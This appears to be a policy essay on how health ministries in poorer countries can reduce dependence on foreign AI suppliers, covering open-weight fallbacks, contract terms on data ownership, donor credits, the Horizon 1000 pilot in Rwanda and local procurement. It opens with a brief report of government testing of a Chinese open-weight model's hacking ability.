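In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading closed American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got the same results from them.

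A model's skill at hacking is a poor guide to how it would do in a clinic. Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is smaller in general use and that a country's fallback may now be a capable general-purpose system. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were probably some months behind the frontier on everyday tasks. Smaller models trail by more, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best ones that run on a single consumer chip were a year or less behind. The lag may be longer in languages that the usual tests don't cover.

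Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, Chinese models rose from less than 2 percent of use in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try different models, so the figure likely overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

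Graylin and Rosenwasser also describe how quickly competitors exploited the June cutoff. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model a day later. Training a model takes longer than a day or two, so the order probably influenced the timing and marketing more than the decision to build. Rio's model is based on Alibaba's Qwen, as are Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, all three would need a new base for later versions.

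The supply of open models could shrink for several reasons. Leicht doubts that companies will keep giving away their best models, because it is hard to earn money that way, and he notes that Beijing could change its policy once other countries rely on Chinese releases. The US government may also intervene. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, although the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, argued that open models appeal to buyers because no country can suddenly ban their use (CEPA). Companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite.

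Such restrictions would probably work through American companies. A ministry that ran Qwen on an American cloud platform might lose it, while one with its own copy and servers would not. A ministry can store a copy for almost nothing. The copy would slowly go out of date, but falling behind over two years does much less harm than losing the model overnight.

Running a large model takes far more hardware than storing it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the ministry would need at least 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to load the model, and more to serve many nurses at once. A model with 105 billion parameters, the size of Sarvam's largest, would fit on one such chip.

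Many countries have no suitable chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study that found large public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees open-weight models as one of the few routes to local capacity for poorer countries, because they can run smaller versions on ordinary servers. He also warns that cheap access to a foreign service doesn't give a country the skill to adapt a model. A country without chips could still rent them from several foreign hosts. It would still depend on foreign hosts, but not on any single one, because they can all run the same model.

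### Where the two sides agree

The World Bank's recommendations leave more room for local capacity than its warning suggests. It advises most countries to use several suppliers for each part of their AI systems, make sure the parts work together, use open-weight models and bargain jointly with other countries. Leicht wants governments to own the software that connects their services to AI, so that they can replace the underlying model. He would also keep a weaker developer in a friendly country as a shared fallback. Vota wants local engineers to adapt open models. Woodward and Rogoyski take the risk of withdrawal more seriously than Vota does, but they would pay for much the same skills.

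These measures help against all three risks. A ministry that can switch models can refuse a price rise and recover from a cutoff, and one that can adapt a model can fix it when it doesn't suit the ministry's needs.

A government can treat the ability to switch as insurance and compare its cost with the harm it prevents. Suppose a sudden cutoff would do $40 million of damage, and a fallback costing $1 million a year would reduce that to $10 million. The fallback is worth buying if the chance of a cutoff is more than about 3.3 percent a year. One brief cutoff in June 2026 is too little evidence to estimate that chance, but it makes an estimate near zero hard to defend.

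The fallback has to work when clinics need it. If staff have never used it, they will discover problems such as unreadable records or a forgotten password only during a crisis. The ministry could run a few clinics on the fallback for a week each year and have the nurses report what went wrong.

The two sides still disagree about who should get the government's orders. Raghavan wants the state to buy from Indian developers first, while Leicht would give national developers limited support and never force anyone to use their products. The ministry could partly satisfy both by paying the local firm to maintain the fallback. The firm would get a steady customer and some practice, and the nurses could keep using the better foreign model. This would not support a firm that wants to train large models from scratch, and Raghavan would probably say that it leaves the local firm with too few users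 to improve.

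## Which terms of provision build local capacity?

Paying the local firm to run the health ministry's fallback is one of several terms that a ministry or donor can write into an agreement. Nobody knows which terms work best for AI. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) looks for lessons in nine international funds, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund, but acknowledges that no published research shows which kinds of financing build AI capacity in poor countries. The case for each term therefore rests on experience with other aid and other software, and on the term's cost.

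### Before anyone signs a contract

The ministry has the most bargaining power before its nurses start using the free model. In its chapter on procurement, the World Bank warns that cheap pilots, partnerships and donor-funded packages can lock a government in early. As a system collects records of past questions, settings and connections to other software, it becomes more useful and harder to leave. Because none of this goes through the procurement office, the ministry has in effect already chosen its supplier by the time it signs a contract.

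A ministry offered a free model would probably do better to make it compete with other bids during the pilot rather than before it. The ministry could write a short list of terms that every donor must accept, then let the pilot start. If the free model provides care worth $10 million a year more than the local tool, patients would lose $5 million worth of care while waiting for a six-month tender.

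### Credits for one supplier or for any

Credits tied to one supplier make it harder to switch suppliers when the credits run out. If the ministry could spend its credits with any supplier, it could use the best model for each task, and might hire the local firm to transcribe patients' speech.

A ministry can spend cash more freely than tied credits, but the cash buys less usage. Suppose a company is willing to spend $1 million, which is enough for it to supply usage worth $2.5 million. It could give the ministry $2.5 million in tied credits or $1 million in cash. At the same prices, the cash would buy 60 percent less usage.

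A partnership between a company and a foundation can avoid some of this loss. In Anthropic's partnership with the Gates Foundation, the credits are for Claude, but the foundation's grants need not be. A ministry could use the tied credits for most clinics and ask the foundation to pay a second supplier for the rest. If the second supplier handled a tenth of the usage, this would cost about $250,000 a year and let the ministry compare the two suppliers in practice.

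The ministry also needs the right to change suppliers. The World Bank recommends contracts that avoid exclusivity, require standard connections between systems, limit later price increases and let the government hold a new tender. It would apply these terms most strictly where failure does the most harm, such as in identity checks or decisions about who gets benefits. Lock-in matters less for software that drafts letters.

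The Gates Foundation also looks for interoperable, open-source tools "wherever possible," its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Beaty (2026) in *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws*. That phrase leaves a lot of room for exceptions. The foundation also has little to choose from. According to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, no AI system has yet qualified as a digital public good, a label for open software and data that meet a UN-backed standard.

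Portability takes staff time, because someone has to check each change on two models instead of one. If that takes half the time of two engineers who each earn $30,000 a year, it costs $30,000 a year.

### Who owns the data and the adapted model

The World Bank wants contracts to state that the government owns the records a system builds up, including nurses' questions, staff corrections and settings, and can export them in a usable format. Otherwise, a ministry that changes supplier has to start over without them.

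A fine-tuned model is harder for a supplier to take away. If a health ministry fine-tunes a closed model, the new parameters normally stay on the supplier's servers. The ministry can still own the training data, such as ten thousand clinic conversations with doctors' corrections, and get written permission to train other models on it. Repeating the fine-tuning on a rival model would then cost little. If the ministry starts from an open-weight model, it can own the adapted parameters as well.

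Anthropic and the Gates Foundation will publish the African-language data they collect so that any developer can use it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*. Google's WAXAL recordings are also public, and African universities kept ownership of them. A ministry could ask for both public release and local ownership.

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years. About 10 percent of it, roughly $100 million, will go to digital foundations such as datasets in neglected languages (allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026)). A set of 2,000 clinic conversations costs about $20,000 in doctors' time, so a small part of that $100 million could pay for a set in every poor country.

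Owning the data may mean receiving fewer credits, because the supplier can't learn from nurses' questions. The clause also protects only what nurses type into the official system. The World Bank cites a survey of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, in which nearly 70 percent preferred free public AI tools to their employer's, and almost half had uploaded sensitive data to public platforms. Even with a good contract, nurses who find the official tool clumsy are likely to enter sensitive data into public ones.

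### Paying local firms to adapt and run the system

Local engineers learn most from a foreign model if somebody pays them to adapt it and keep it working. The Gates Foundation is doing this in Rwanda, where it gave eFiche, a Kigali company, $2.2 million over three years to apply AI in primary care, according to the foundation's *eFiche Limited* (2025). That is about $740,000 a year, or twice the payroll of a firm with a dozen engineers at $30,000 each. Rural clinics in Rwanda already used eFiche's records system, according to the Global Fund, a health funder. The company therefore had customers before the grant and may keep them after it.

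The Gates Foundation's *Fab AI Foundation* (2026) describes another grant, of almost $4 million over 29 months, to fine-tune small open-source models for African classrooms and develop local education-technology firms. The work could help African firms a great deal, but the recipient is in Geneva, so those firms will get only the money it passes on to them.

A donor that requires its grantee to spend, say, half the budget locally would do better to count salaries paid to engineers who work in the country than payments to local firms. A local company with three employees could win a contract and forward the money to a foreign supplier. Gavi similarly pays more for making a vaccine's ingredient in Africa than for filling vials there.

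Rwanda's government can find such firms through its Public Procurement for Innovation framework. An agency describes a problem instead of specifying a product, and firms compete in stages and keep the rights to what they build. Suppose the ministry pays five firms $20,000 each for a prototype, two of them $100,000 each for a trial in clinics, and the winner $400,000 to run the service. The competition costs $700,000, of which $180,000 goes to firms that lose. Some of that is a real cost, but it also gives the losing firms practice they would not otherwise have had.

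### Independent tests before renewal

A donor can also make each year's money depend on results. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend tying funding and renewal to regular reports on outcomes. Velasco and colleagues propose a first round of about 12 months, with independent experts reviewing the work.

A donor's view of a program can depend on which outcome it measures. In clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company, an AI tool that checks clinicians' decisions reduced the errors that reviewers found in patient records. A later trial of a separate version, AI Consult 2.0, found no significant change in how often treatment failed within 14 days (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results*). The tool may still have helped, because treatment failures may be too rare for a trial to detect a modest improvement. But a donor that looked only at records would have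 renewed the program without knowing whether patients got better.

Following patients for two weeks costs much more than reading their files, and the World Bank notes that governments usually need academic partners and outside money for such studies. Three percent of a $10 million grant would provide $300,000. If a product fails its test, the ministry should also use the same money to try another supplier. If the grant ends instead, clinics lose a service they have come to rely on.

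### The bill in year five

If a grant covers usage worth $2.5 million a year at today's prices for four years, the ministry pays $2.5 million × p × u in year five, where p is the year-five price divided by today's price and u is year-five usage divided by today's usage.

| Prices over the four years | Usage unchanged | Usage up fourfold | Usage up sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | $2.5 million | $10 million | $40 million |
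| Halve every two years | $0.63 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Halve every year | $0.16 million | $0.63 million | $2.5 million |

Falling prices alone are therefore not a plan for when the subsidy ends. If a pilot in 50 clinics spread to 800, usage would grow sixteenfold, and the ministry would owe $2.5 million even after prices had halved every year for four years. The finance minister would have to find that money, though it could well be a good purchase because it would buy sixteen times as many answers.

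Which row applies depends largely on the model the ministry chooses. The cheapest models have come close to the bottom row, while the most advanced ones have not. In year three, before the bill arrives, the ministry should test whether a cheaper model answers nurses' questions well enough. It could also cap its spending and decide in advance to drop letter-writing before it drops questions about doses. If prices halve every year, a $1 million cap would buy 6.4 times today's usage in year five.

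When prices are falling, clinics face a smaller bill at the end of a grant if the donor promises a fixed amount of usage rather than a fixed dollar amount of credits. If prices halve every year and the donor gives $2.5 million in credits each year for four years, the credits buy eight times as much usage in year four as in year one. Clinics that use all of it will face a $1.25 million bill in year five, even if their usage stops growing. If the donor instead promises the year-one amount of usage each year, the year-five bill is $0.16 million, and supplying the usage costs about $4.7 million over the four years instead of $10 million.

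A ministry could ask the donor to commit the full $10 million anyway and put the difference into a reserve. Velasco and colleagues recommend reserves that cover 12 months of spending, along with funding cycles of three to five years. But fixed usage keeps the model out of clinics that would benefit from it, so the limit should probably rise as the treasury takes on a share of the bill.

Usage is only part of the cost. The World Bank argues that governments fund technology as if the launch were the main expense, but that most of the cost of AI comes later and neglected systems get worse. It recommends a permanent internal team with its own budget line. A team of five engineers at $30,000 each would cost $150,000 a year, about as much as usage in the cheapest case.

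### Horizon 1000

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support to a pilot program in African clinics. The program aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028 (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). It began with plans for more than 50 clinics in Rwanda (Courthouse News, *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics under a new Gates Foundation*). Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are due to follow (Cullinan, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions to African Healthcare*, 2026).

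The program averages $50,000 per clinic, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't break down the total into cash and OpenAI's own services. The program looks well targeted, because Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, against a recommended four, so a tool that helps those workers probably displaces little.

The announcement contains no terms on who will own the clinics' data, the records of health workers' questions, or any model adapted to Rwandan care. Beaty reports that the Gates Foundation has a general rule requiring companies to offer poorer countries whatever they develop with it "without any markup." For AI, that could mean charging only the cost of running the model, or adding a share of the training cost. The two prices could be far apart, so a contract should specify the lower one.

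Rwanda is in a better position than most countries to ask for this. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said that models must be trained on Rwanda's own data and that the government was also talking to Anthropic. A government with two interested suppliers can refuse bad terms from either. The Gates Foundation has also pledged up to $7.5 million over three years to the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which supports AI development and use in the country (allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026)).

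Horizon 1000 could also pay local developers to build speech tools in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, which would create orders they could not have won alone. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan organization that develops AI in Kinyarwanda, warned that clinical tools that don't work in the language would be a serious barrier to care. His organization could benefit from demand for such tools, but his warning is plausible because few Rwandans speak English.

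Bill Gates wants people in Africa to have a free AI health adviser, so a government, a donor or OpenAI has to pay for it. The announcement includes no funding after 2028. If each of the 1,000 clinics saw 100 patients a day for 300 days a year, and the AI cost 5 cents a patient, the usage would cost $1.5 million a year.

Internet access would add to that cost. Ingabire says Rwanda has extended it to about 97 percent of the population, but the Global Fund, citing the health ministry, reports that only 36 percent of the country's 1,300 small clinics are connected and 54 percent have a working computer. At $50 a month each, connecting 1,000 clinics would cost $600,000 a year. Four governments could afford to share the total of $2.1 million if they budget for it before the program ends. The total could be several times as much at today's prices for the most advanced models, or with longer conversations.

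### The government as first customer

Government purchases equal 15 to 22 percent of national output in many developing countries, according to the World Bank, so ministries can help a local AI firm a lot by buying from it. The French government's policy of favoring open-source software led to more contributions to open-source projects, more software start-ups and more jobs in the digital sector. France already had plenty of programmers, so a country with a few dozen AI engineers shouldn't expect the same response.

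The main objection to buying locally is that public offices may get weak products, as Brazil's did with protected computers. Food donors who bought grain locally could check that it was edible, but a bad medical answer is easy to miss. A ministry can reduce the risk by promising to buy only what passes a test. Suppose it commits to buying 10 million answers at 3 cents each from any company whose speech tool understands at least 90 percent of a secret set of clinic recordings. It would spend $300,000 if a company passes and nothing if none does, and a local firm could use the promise to seek a loan.

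The World Bank calls this an advance market commitment and suggests that several governments could make one together. Countries that share Swahili, for example, could combine their orders. However, a foreign company could win the contract, and a tool that passes the test this year may be out of date before the ministry has bought all 10 million answers. Shorter commitments and a new test each year would reduce the risk of buying an outdated tool, but they would also guarantee the winner less revenue to justify its investment.

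### Public compute

Governments can also give local firms cheap access to chips, as India does. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend public support for the computing needed to fine-tune and run models. Velasco and colleagues argue that basic computing facilities attract little private money and need long-term public finance.

Most poor countries could begin by renting chips. A fine-tuning project that used eight chips for two weeks, at $3 per chip per hour, would cost about $8,000, and a hundred such projects a year would cost about $800,000. A government that borrows to buy chips, perhaps through EXIM's ExportAI initiative, may still be repaying the loan when the chips become obsolete.

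Somebody has to decide who gets the subsidized chips, so well-connected firms may capture the contracts. A company might also use the chips for work it would have paid for anyway. Velasco and colleagues suggest independent reviewers, random audits and a rule that no funder holds more than 20 percent of the votes. Under that rule, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation together could hold at most 40 percent of the votes in a program like Horizon 1000. These safeguards suit a large fund but would be too much for an $800,000 scheme. A scheme that small could instead give every qualified applicant one $8,000 project and require each to publish its results before getting another.

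### Limits on free and below-cost offers

A government could also forbid foreign companies from charging less than it costs them to run their models. This would probably require a new law, because existing anti-dumping and competition rules would rarely apply to free chatbots. The objection is that poor people would pay the higher price. At a billion answers a year, a minimum price of one cent per answer would cost users $10 million a year, or drive them away from a service that many of them can't replace.

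A narrower rule could cover only public contracts and require officials to compare the cost of bids over the whole period the ministry expects to use the service. Suppose a ministry needs 10 million answers a year. A foreign company offers three free years and then charges 7 cents an answer, while a local firm charges 3 cents throughout. Over three years the foreign bid costs nothing and the local one costs $900,000, but over seven years the foreign bid is more expensive, at $2.8 million compared with $2.1 million. If the foreign company charged 5 cents after the free years, its bid would cost $2 million over seven years and should win, provided its product is as good.

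This comparison only works if the foreign company commits to a later price in writing. Some companies will refuse, since they don't know their costs four years ahead. The ministry could then ask for a maximum price, and assume that any bid without one will rise to the current list price. Patients would still get the cheap service wherever it is likely to stay cheap. The rule wouldn't help a local company that sells chatbots to the public, because people choose free apps without a tender.
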